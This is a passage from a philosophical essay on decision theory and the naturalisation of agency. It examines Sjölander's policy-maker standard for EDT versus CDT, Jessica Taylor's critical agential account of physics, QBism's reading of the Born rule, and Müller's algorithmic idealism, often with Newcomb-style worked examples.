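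Price's revised account of causation is circular, but the circularity is harmless given what the account is for. It would ruin a definition meant for someone who had no idea what a counterfactual was, but nobody who deliberates is in that position. People often improve their understanding of something by using it, as when a biologist uses her own eyes to study the eye through a microscope.

Even if the circle is harmless, it may not help us choose between rival kinds of supposition. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent who asks which rule it would be best to follow will judge each rule by what following it is evidence for, so she will favour EDT. A CDT agent who asks the same question after the being has filled the boxes will find that following EDT costs her $1,000. Each agent's standard favours her own rule, so asking the question doesn't settle their dispute.

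Counting results does not avoid causal assumptions if the count is used to recommend a way of choosing. An observer could verify that animals that compared alternatives left more offspring without assuming anything about causes. But someone who recommends comparing alternatives on this basis also assumes that the comparing helped to produce the offspring.

### A policy-maker outside the population

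A recent attempt to settle the dispute between EDT and CDT shows how easily an outside intervener gets back in. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often call one theory better than another without saying what would make it better, and proposes a standard. Imagine a policy-maker who can impose a decision theory on a whole population, perhaps through education. The score of a theory *d* is

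E(U(*d*)),

where U(*d*) is the utility a person would get if somebody set her decision theory to *d*, and E is the average over the population. To calculate it, one deletes the equation that normally determines which theory each person follows, just as Pearl deletes the equation for Y.

Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT if the beliefs people use in applying a theory are correct and the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts. Under the same conditions, a new rule called personal decision theory scores at least as well as any other. It tells each person to do what would be best for her in particular, whereas Sjölander defines EDT and CDT by averages over the population. Suppose that smoking would give 60 per cent of people a utility of 1 and the rest 0, and that not smoking would give the 60 per cent 0 and the rest 1. If everyone followed CDT,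 they would all smoke and average utility would be 0.6, whereas under personal decision theory each person would do what suited her and the average would be 1.

The model treats a person as a complete list of the outside factors that determine everything about her, including what she does. To follow the new rule perfectly, she must know exactly what she would get from each act, given that list. But the list and the imposed theory together leave her only one act. The other act has a well-defined utility only because the modeller can replace the equation for her act with another value.

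In Newcomb's problem, the theory a person follows can affect the prediction directly, so the proof doesn't apply. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor predicts "both boxes". With the usual payoffs, and a predictor accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, imposing CDT earns each person an extra $1,000 but costs her $1,000,000 × Δ on average. CDT therefore does better only if Δ is less than 0.001. If the predictor can detect the imposed theory and Δ is 0.98, people earn $979,000 more on average under EDT.

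Suppose instead that the being looks only at whether people went to university. As it happens, all graduates follow EDT and everyone else follows CDT, so its predictions have always been right. Graduates get $1,000,000 and the others get $1,000. But imposing a theory on people doesn't change their education, so Δ is zero and CDT scores $1,000 higher. A policy-maker who reasoned as EDT recommends would look at how the followers of each theory actually do and promote EDT. This way of scoring therefore assumes that the causal side of the old dispute is right before any theory has been tested. Sjölander partly acknowledges this, saying that the right measure depends on the perspective one adopts.

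The policy-maker is also a physical system, and her decisions have causes. If we add her to the model, her decision becomes one of the variables that determine which theory people follow, and to compare her policies we have to imagine somebody else setting that variable. This hardly matters for a real legislator, who can leave herself out of a model of smokers and still get useful answers. But the woman at the table can't leave herself out, because the act she wants to evaluate is her own.

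## Accounts of physics that start from the agent

Because an agent can't leave itself out of its model of the world, Jessica Taylor proposes starting the model with the agent. According to Taylor, the usual decision theories start from physics, use it to work out what each act would lead to, and then define an agent as something that picks acts for their results. Taylor reverses this order by taking agents as basic, defining the consequences of an act by what an agent could find out by acting, and building physics from claims about consequences. If this works, choice doesn't have to be fitted into physics afterwards, because physics is already about what agents can do.

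Taylor calls this a critical agential account. It is agential because it describes the world from the standpoint of an agent who can observe, think and act. It is critical because it treats all the agent's beliefs as conjectures, which the agent should give up if they contradict each other or the agent's observations. This follows Karl Popper's view that a scientific hypothesis must be refutable by observation. Taylor also holds that what a law means for an agent depends on what the agent could do to refute it.

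The account assumes that agents can act, so it doesn't explain how a collection of atoms comes to have options. Taylor replies that a theory of decisions would have no purpose without this assumption, because even if each act could be given a score, nobody could choose the best one. As Taylor defines the naturalisation problem, solving it only requires showing how choice could be compatible with physics, so a solution may assume that people choose. But Taylor then has to show that this assumption doesn't contradict what physics implies about the agent's own body.

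### What an agent could refute

Suppose the woman at the table wonders whether "I will take the ten" is a law of nature. She can refute it by taking the five. She can also refute "I will do whatever the function *f* returns", provided she can calculate *f* first and then do something else. Taylor concludes that neither statement is a law for her. The argument rules out only a strong kind of determinism, in which her act is fixed by a function she knows and can calculate. Most determinists don't claim that anyone knows such a function.

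A reader objects in *Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics* that this differs from ordinary refutation. If you open a box that you think contains a pear and find an apple, you learn that your belief was already false before you looked. The woman would make "I will take the ten" false by taking the five. If she takes the ten, what she would have seen on taking the five is no evidence against the statement. Taylor could answer that a law, such as the law of gravity, is something nobody can make false. But the woman can make the statement about the ten false only if she can take the five, and a determinist may doubt that she can.

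Claims about consequences fit ordinary refutation better. If "when I take the ten, I will see a ten in my hand" is false, she can find this out by taking the ten. She can also test a list of such claims, one for each bill, although she will take only one bill. If the list is false, at least one of its claims is false, and she could discover this by taking the bill that claim is about. Taylor regards such a list as a possible starting point for decision theory, since it gives a consequence for every act.

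Causal claims about other things work in the same way. Only an agent who can strike the match can refute "If someone strikes the match, it will light", by striking it and seeing the result. This view is close to the agency theory of causation, and it has the same difficulty with causes that nobody can control.

Taylor's example of a physical law is a falling object. The agent chooses a height *h*, in whole millimetres, and drops the object, while a camera records its height every millisecond. Constant gravity implies that after *t* milliseconds the printout will show a height of about

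*h* − 0.0049*t*²

until the object lands. From 1,000 millimetres, for example, it should have fallen to about 804 after 200 milliseconds. If the law fails for some height the agent can choose, she can find this out by choosing it. She can't test in this way whether gravity is the same everywhere. Taylor allows her to believe such things, but their meaning is then less precise than that of the claims she can test.

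Starting physics from the agent makes it hard to say how agents came to exist. Nobody was there four billion years ago to test whether the seas were warm. If the claim that they were warm is about what a geologist could find in rocks today, it seems to be about the rocks rather than the seas. If it is about what an agent would have found by measuring the seas, it depends on a supposition about someone who didn't exist.

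The reader makes a similar point about experiments in general. To explain what it would take to refute a theory, we need claims such as "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false". We don't need to add "and I could have run it", so a determinist can accept the first claim and deny the second. Taylor answered that the two seem equivalent, but the first can be true when nobody could run the experiment. For example, the claim that a thermometer at the centre of the Sun would read about 15 million degrees is informative, even though no one could put one there. The account therefore seems to need counterfactuals more than agency.

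### Effectively running on a computer

So far the agent has tested only things outside herself. To extend physics to the agent's own mind, Taylor supposes that the agent is considering a computer, C, which takes input from a sensor, such as a camera, and sends output to a motor. C keeps a full history of its inputs, outputs and internal states. The agent can use this history to check whether C has followed a given program, though only for the states C has reached.

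She can then ask whether she runs on C herself. Taylor gives two ways in which she might find that she doesn't.

- There is some policy she could adopt that would lead her to observe one thing at a certain time while C observed something else.
- There is some policy she could adopt that would lead her to do one thing at a certain time while C did something else.

If neither is the case, she "effectively runs on" C. An agent can effectively run on several computers at once, because matching one doesn't prevent her from matching another. The program on the identical machines Left and Right can therefore conclude that it runs on both, without having to determine which one it really is. It also doesn't need a copy of its own source code, which infra-Bayesian physicalism would require.

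But the agent can't fully check the hypothesis, because it covers every policy she could adopt and she will adopt only one. The conditions may also be too weak. A puppet that received the same camera feed as the woman and had motors wired to copy her movements would match her whatever she did, but nobody would say that she ran on it. Taylor adds the word "effectively" to allow for this sort of gap, and doesn't claim that the two conditions capture everything we mean by running on a computer.

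The conditions also don't cover other agents. The woman can test whether she runs on a certain brain, but the account doesn't explain what it would mean for the man across the table to run on his. So far he is just another object whose movements she can predict. Taylor calls the account "near-solipsistic" and leaves defining other agents to later work. This is a serious gap in an account based on scientific testing, because almost everything a scientist believes rests on tests that other people carried out. Taylor suggests treating a whole scientific process as an agent, but the people in it would still have to recognise each other's reports as observations.

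### Looking for contradictions

An agent who believes she runs on C might try to find out what C will do and then do something else. But to learn what C does at step 1,000 by simulating it, she has to run the simulation for 1,000 steps, and by then C has already reached that step. Taylor concludes that she can't defy her own act, because she can't know what it is until she has performed it.

This argument covers only simulation. If C's program is simple enough, she may be able to prove what it will do without running it, as the program that took the five did. Taylor noticed the problem after writing a follow-up, *subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*, and added that the agent may need the chicken rule, which makes her take any act she has proved she won't take. The timing of the simulation therefore does not make the account consistent unless one also restricts what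 sort of program C may run.

A faster computer outside the agent might run a copy of C and show her the result in advance. Her act would then depend on what she saw, so the computer would have to choose a prediction to show the copy before it could work out what she would do. If C always does the opposite of what it sees, no prediction will be correct, as with the box with two lights. Taylor thinks the attempted paradox fails for this reason. But if C takes the ten whatever it sees, the computer can show it "ten" and be right. The woman would then have a perfectly reliable prediction of her act, yet Taylor's account would still imply that she could refute it at will. In the discussion of the follow-up post, Taylor claims only that free will is compatible with perfect predictors as long as the agent can't observe their predictions of her future acts. This claim doesn't cover the simple case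 of a predictable person who hears a correct prediction.

Taylor also considers whether the hand's movement has one cause too many, since both C's output and the woman's choice move it. Taylor asks how the woman could intervene on C's output at one o'clock. She could build a circuit at noon that will force the output to be "five". Her choice at one o'clock would then make no difference to C, and she would not effectively be running on C at that moment. If she builds no circuit, her choice at one o'clock determines the output. She can't both force the output with a circuit and determine it by her choice at one o'clock, so the two interventions never compete.

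This doesn't fully answer the worry in the case without the circuit, where the agent's choice and C's output occur together and each seems sufficient to move the hand. A physicalist can say that the two are the same event, but Taylor can't, because in the follow-up post Taylor holds that the agent is distinct from the computer she runs on. Taylor could say that the agent can't vary one without the other, so on this account of causation there is nothing further to ask, but that won't satisfy anyone who already doubts the account.

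The last possible problem is epiphenomenalism, the view that the mind has no effect on anything physical. Physics might explain every movement of the woman's body without mentioning an agent. Taylor replies that physics explains observations, and that people test its explanations by experiment. If nobody observed or acted, we would have no reason to believe in physics. This is a good argument against denying that scientists observe and act. Drescher doesn't deny this, since he thinks observing and acting are physical processes, and we can rely on observation to learn that observation is physical.

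Taylor says that none of this proves the account consistent, and has since described it as underspecified or problematic in places.

### The account applied to decisions

In the follow-up post, Taylor's agent works out what each possible act would imply, given her beliefs, and takes the act with the best result. In the case of the two bills, she believes that C controls the hand and will choose whichever bill she chooses. She therefore expects ten dollars if she chooses the ten and five if she chooses the five.

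In a prisoner's dilemma between C and an identical computer, an agent who follows CDT varies only C's act and defects. Taylor's agent varies "my act" and believes that both computers will match it, so she cooperates. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

Taylor counts it as an advantage that the account, unlike functional decision theory, never requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't. The agent considers only its own acts, which the account treats as open. However, Taylor came to see the rule as very similar to EDT, so it is subject to the same old dispute about whether a choice in Newcomb's problem should count as evidence for what is already in the box.

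Under this rule, the best choice also differs before and after the agent learns something. Suppose a reliable predictor forecasts whether the agent would hand over $10 if asked, and then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if she forecast that the agent would pay. Before the toss, deciding to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10 = $499,995. Once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses $10, so Taylor's agent refuses, although before the toss it would have wanted itself to pay. Taylor suspects the fault lies in treating an agent as a single line of observations and acts, but does not develop an alternative.

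### The inside view and the outside view

Drescher looks at a choice machine from outside and regards everything it will ever do as already fixed. Taylor rejects this, holding that nobody can occupy a standpoint outside all agents and that what an agent is about to do is still open from her own standpoint.

One reader of the follow-up post argued that the third-person view should take precedence when the two conflict, just as a man who feels like a million dollars isn't a millionaire if the money isn't in his bank account. Taylor compared the two views to frames of reference in special relativity, where observers moving at different speeds can assign different speeds to the same object without either being wrong. The reader replied that some things, such as the speed of light, are the same for all observers in relativity, and that nothing in the theory makes determinism relative.

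The comparison has another weakness. Relativity has equations for converting one observer's measurements into another's. Taylor would need a similar rule for getting from "C will output 'ten'" to "I can take either bill", and hasn't provided one. A third-personalist would welcome such a rule, because it would show how to derive the woman's options from a physical description.

Taylor doesn't expect to disagree with Drescher about the result of any experiment, so the choice between their accounts has to depend on other considerations, such as which cases each can handle. Suppose that both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, the predictor never makes a mistake, and the woman can see the million. She can infer that she will take one box, and Taylor has to exclude this sort of advance knowledge. Drescher's account covers the case and recommends taking one box. Drescher can also explain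 why the woman chooses and a falling stone doesn't, whereas Taylor starts from an agent and never says which physical things are agents.

Drescher, however, has no formal theory of what would happen if the machine acted differently. Taylor's agent gets such claims from her own conjectures, but she needs a way to exclude the spurious ones, so Taylor's account has only a small advantage here. Drescher's account therefore looks better unless physics itself turns out to require an agent, and some physicists think that quantum theory does.

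### QBism

Physicists use quantum theory mainly to calculate what they should expect to see if they make a certain measurement. According to QBism (originally short for "quantum Bayesianism"), the theory is a guide to such expectations and doesn't describe a world independent of agents. In *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, Fuchs and Stacey (2025) hold that a quantum state is an agent's set of credences about what she will experience if she acts on something. Two agents can assign different states to the same atom, and if an agent vanished, her quantum state would vanish too. On their view, any action on the world can count as a measurement, including running across a busy road. They treat the measuring device as part of the agent, like a prosthetic hand, and the outcome as her own experience.

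In textbooks, the Born rule gives the probability of each measurement result for a system in a given quantum state. QBists treat it as a norm for making one's credences about different measurements fit together. Fuchs and Stacey show this by rewriting the rule without quantum states. Let *d* be the number of dimensions of the system, which is 2 for the simplest quantum systems. Imagine a reference measurement with *d*² possible results, R<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub> and so on, and let E be a result of some other measurement. The agent has a credence P(R<sub>*i*</sub>) in each reference result and a credence P(E | R<sub>*i*</sub>) that E would follow it. If she plans to make the reference measurement first, the ordinary laws of probability require

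P(E) = Σ P(R<sub>*i*</sub>) × P(E | R<sub>*i*</sub>).

If she plans to skip it, the Born rule requires her credence in E to be

Q(E) = Σ [(*d* + 1) × P(R<sub>*i*</sub>) − 1/*d*] × P(E | R<sub>*i*</sub>).

The difference can be large. Suppose *d* is 2, E is the answer "yes", and the agent has these credences.

| Reference result | Credence in the result | Credence that "yes" would follow it |
|---|---|---|
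| R<sub>1</sub> | 1/2 | 1 |
| R<sub>2</sub> | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| R<sub>3</sub> | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| R<sub>4</sub> | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If she makes the reference measurement first, her credence in "yes" should be 1/2 + 3 × 1/18 = 2/3. If she skips it, the term in square brackets is 1 for the first result and 0 for the others, so she should be certain of "yes". If she gave "yes" a credence of 2/3 either way, she would break the rule and have to change at least one of her credences, but the rule doesn't determine which.

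This form of the rule needs a highly symmetrical reference measurement. Researchers have found one in every dimension from 2 to 196 and in some higher ones, and most expect one to exist in every dimension. If they are wrong, QBists can use less symmetrical measurements, which exist in every dimension but give a more complicated formula. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) adapts earlier QBist arguments to derive a more general rule of this kind, whose quantum version is the Born rule.

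QBism leaves more room for action than a theory that deals only in observations. Its mathematics represents an act by a set of possible results, and what the agent then experiences by one member of that set. But the formula contains no credences about which measurement she will make, and nothing in it describes her choosing one. Spohn's decision model similarly leaves out the causes of the agent's act. Fuchs and Stacey simply call agents "free-willed". They also hold that assigning an outcome probability 1 never guarantees it, so a measurement may give "no" even when the agent is rightly certain of "yes". This indeterminism is more radical than objective chance, but it concerns the result of her act and doesn't explain her control over the act itself.

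It is also unclear why everyone should follow the Born rule. The laws of probability apply in any world, but Fuchs and Stacey think the Born rule is good advice because of what our world is like. Wiltsche (2026), in *The Limit and Its Ground. QBism, Scientific Realism, and the Born Rule*, objects that a rule about what agents ought to believe doesn't obviously imply anything about what exists. David Glick had defended QBism by treating the rule as an objective norm for agents in any world relevantly similar to ours, while admitting that QBists can say very little about what in our world makes the rule apply. Wiltsche replies that one can't pick out the similar worlds without describing ours, and QBists refuse to use quantum theory to describe it.

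Wiltsche's own solution is to treat a perspective as a condition for there being a world to experience, not as a location within a world. This might explain why the rule applies to everyone. But it doesn't help with the naturalisation problem, because the woman at the table is located in a world, and we want to know how she can choose there.

*Quantum Measurement without Ontology* (2026) raises the related objection that QBists require an agent's credences to fit together but not to match objective probabilities. Someone could therefore satisfy the Born rule and still make terrible predictions. QBists can say that she would soon have reason to revise her credences, but not that the quantum state she first assigned was objectively wrong. The paper argues that statements about quantum states are objective when people apply the theory properly.

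QBism accommodates other agents better than Taylor's account does. The physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory while Wigner, outside, assigns a quantum state to the whole laboratory. He thought this state implied, absurdly, that his friend was in suspended animation until he asked her what she had seen. Fuchs and Stacey answer that the state concerns only what Wigner will experience if he opens the door or asks a question. He can believe that she is a person with experiences of her own, and this belief should influence the state he assigns.

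This removes the contradiction, but it leaves the friend's experiences outside Wigner's physics. If Alice describes an experiment to Bob, she can offer him only her credences about her own experiences, which he combines with his credences. *Mutual Recognition in the Philosophy of Physics* (2026) takes up the resulting problem of how people can use quantum theory together when each quantum state expresses only one person's expectations.

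Fuchs and Stacey accept that agents might never have evolved. On their view, agents are therefore basic to quantum theory but not to the world. They hope to find a more general kind of event that occurs everywhere, with or without people, and includes measurement as a special case. If they succeed, physics would again start from something other than an agent, and someone would have to explain how agents arise from such events. Until then, a QBist can use quantum theory to form expectations about the fossils she may find, but not to describe the world before there were any agents.

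### Algorithmic idealism

The physicist Markus Müller shares the QBists' interest in what an observer should expect, but thinks there is an objectively correct answer. He suggested to them that if *x* is everything an agent knows and remembers, there should be one right probability for each thing she might experience next. Fuchs and Stacey reply that no agent has such a complete *x*, and that assigning probabilities always involves a leap of faith.

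Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, is motivated by cases where physics seems to leave open what an observer should expect to experience next. Suppose a machine will scan a woman tonight, destroy her body and make several slightly different copies. She may want to know which copy's experiences to expect. A complete physical description includes one woman now and several later, but it doesn't answer her question. Müller thinks the question still has an answer, so he looks for a law that would provide it.

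He begins with self states, which are patterns containing everything about a person at one moment, including unconscious memories. A self state isn't located anywhere, though brains or computers may represent it. His second postulate is that the chance of each possible next self state, given your current one, is whatever an ideal method of learning from experience would predict.

In the simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a string of 0s and 1s, and each step adds one more bit. Imagine feeding random bits to a universal computer, and let P(*x*) be the probability that its output begins with *x*, after a technical adjustment for programs that stop producing output. The chance that the next bit is *b* is then

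P(*b* | *x*) = P(*xb*) / P(*x*).

Short programs are more likely to come up at random, so the next bit will probably continue whatever pattern has a short description. After *n* 1s in a row, for example, the chance of a 0 is roughly of the order of 1/*n* for most values of *n*. AIXI weights programs in much the same way but uses the weights as credences about its environment, whereas Müller treats them as a law of nature that acts directly on self states.

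An apparent external world then follows from a theorem. Let μ be any process that a computer could simulate, and let *K*(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. With a probability of at least 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>, the observer's chances will converge to those given by μ. She will then seem to live in a world governed by μ, even though she isn't in any world. This probability is at least about one in a million for a process with a 20-bit program, and about one in a billion for one with a 30-bit program. The theorem favours simple worlds, but it gives only a minimum probability for each world, and that minimum is tiny for a world that takes thousands of bits to describe.

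Müller also tries to account for other people. Suppose the laws of your world make it almost certain that you will see your friend Bob watch the sunrise tomorrow. The self state that Bob's brain represents has its own chances of what comes next. In the bit model, these two sets of chances converge as Bob's self state accumulates information, so in this sense you share a world with him.

They can differ if his self state is too simple, or if someone interferes. In one of Müller's examples, you run a simulation containing a person called Charlie and suddenly put a giant pink rabbit outside her house. On your screen, Charlie sees the rabbit. But the chances for her self state depend only on that state, which you didn't change, so Charlie herself will probably experience an ordinary day without rabbits. Most people would say that a theory doesn't give you a shared world if it lets you watch Charlie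 see something she almost certainly won't experience.

*Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) sets out a more recent version of the theory, followed by McQueen's objections and Müller's replies. McQueen asks what the probabilities are probabilities of. If a self is something that jumps from one self state to the next, a relative you are talking to might jump to an unlikely state and leave behind a body with no self in it. If a self is only a series of connected states, something has to connect them. The usual candidate is a continuous history in a physical world, but self states have no such history because they aren't in a world.

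Müller answers that the theory needs self states but no selves, and that physicists also use quantum probabilities without agreeing on what they mean. When an agent is repeatedly duplicated, some copies will see very improbable sequences and reject the theory, but Müller says you are unlikely to be one of them. This reply relies on the use of "you" that McQueen wanted him to explain. Müller grants that the meaning of the probabilities needs more work, since nobody can check them by repeating such an experiment and counting the results from outside.

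Müller and McQueen also disagree about Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of disordered matter, complete with false memories. In some models of the universe they far outnumber ordinary brains, so an observer might conclude that she is probably one and will soon fall apart. Müller holds that she is neither kind of brain, only a self state that both kinds represent, and that her next experience will probably be ordinary because an ordinary experience would continue the pattern in her memories. McQueen objects that a self state includes unconscious information, which might reflect the chaos around the brain and make its collapse predictable. Müller replies that the surroundings of nearly all such brains are random and so almost unconnected to the brains' contents. But he accepts that an observer who knows only part of her self state needs a further rule for forming credences.

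Müller counts the fact that we seem to live in a world with simple laws as evidence for his theory. Realists expect to see such a world too, so this does little to favour either view. The theory also makes distinctive predictions, such as what the woman will experience after the machine copies her, but nobody could verify these for anyone else. A later version would be more impressive if it predicted some features of quantum theory, as Müller hopes. He also wants to replace the bit model, in which observers never forget anything.

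Even if all this succeeded, it would not give the woman a choice between the bills. In the bit model, all that happens is that another bit arrives. Her self state fixes the chance that she will next find herself holding the ten, and the model doesn't represent her act separately. Müller treats intervention and free will as higher-level phenomena that may appear within the apparent world, and refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that determinism doesn't rule them out. To explain how she can take either bill, he would therefore need an account such as Drescher's or List's, applied to the physics of the world she seems to live in.
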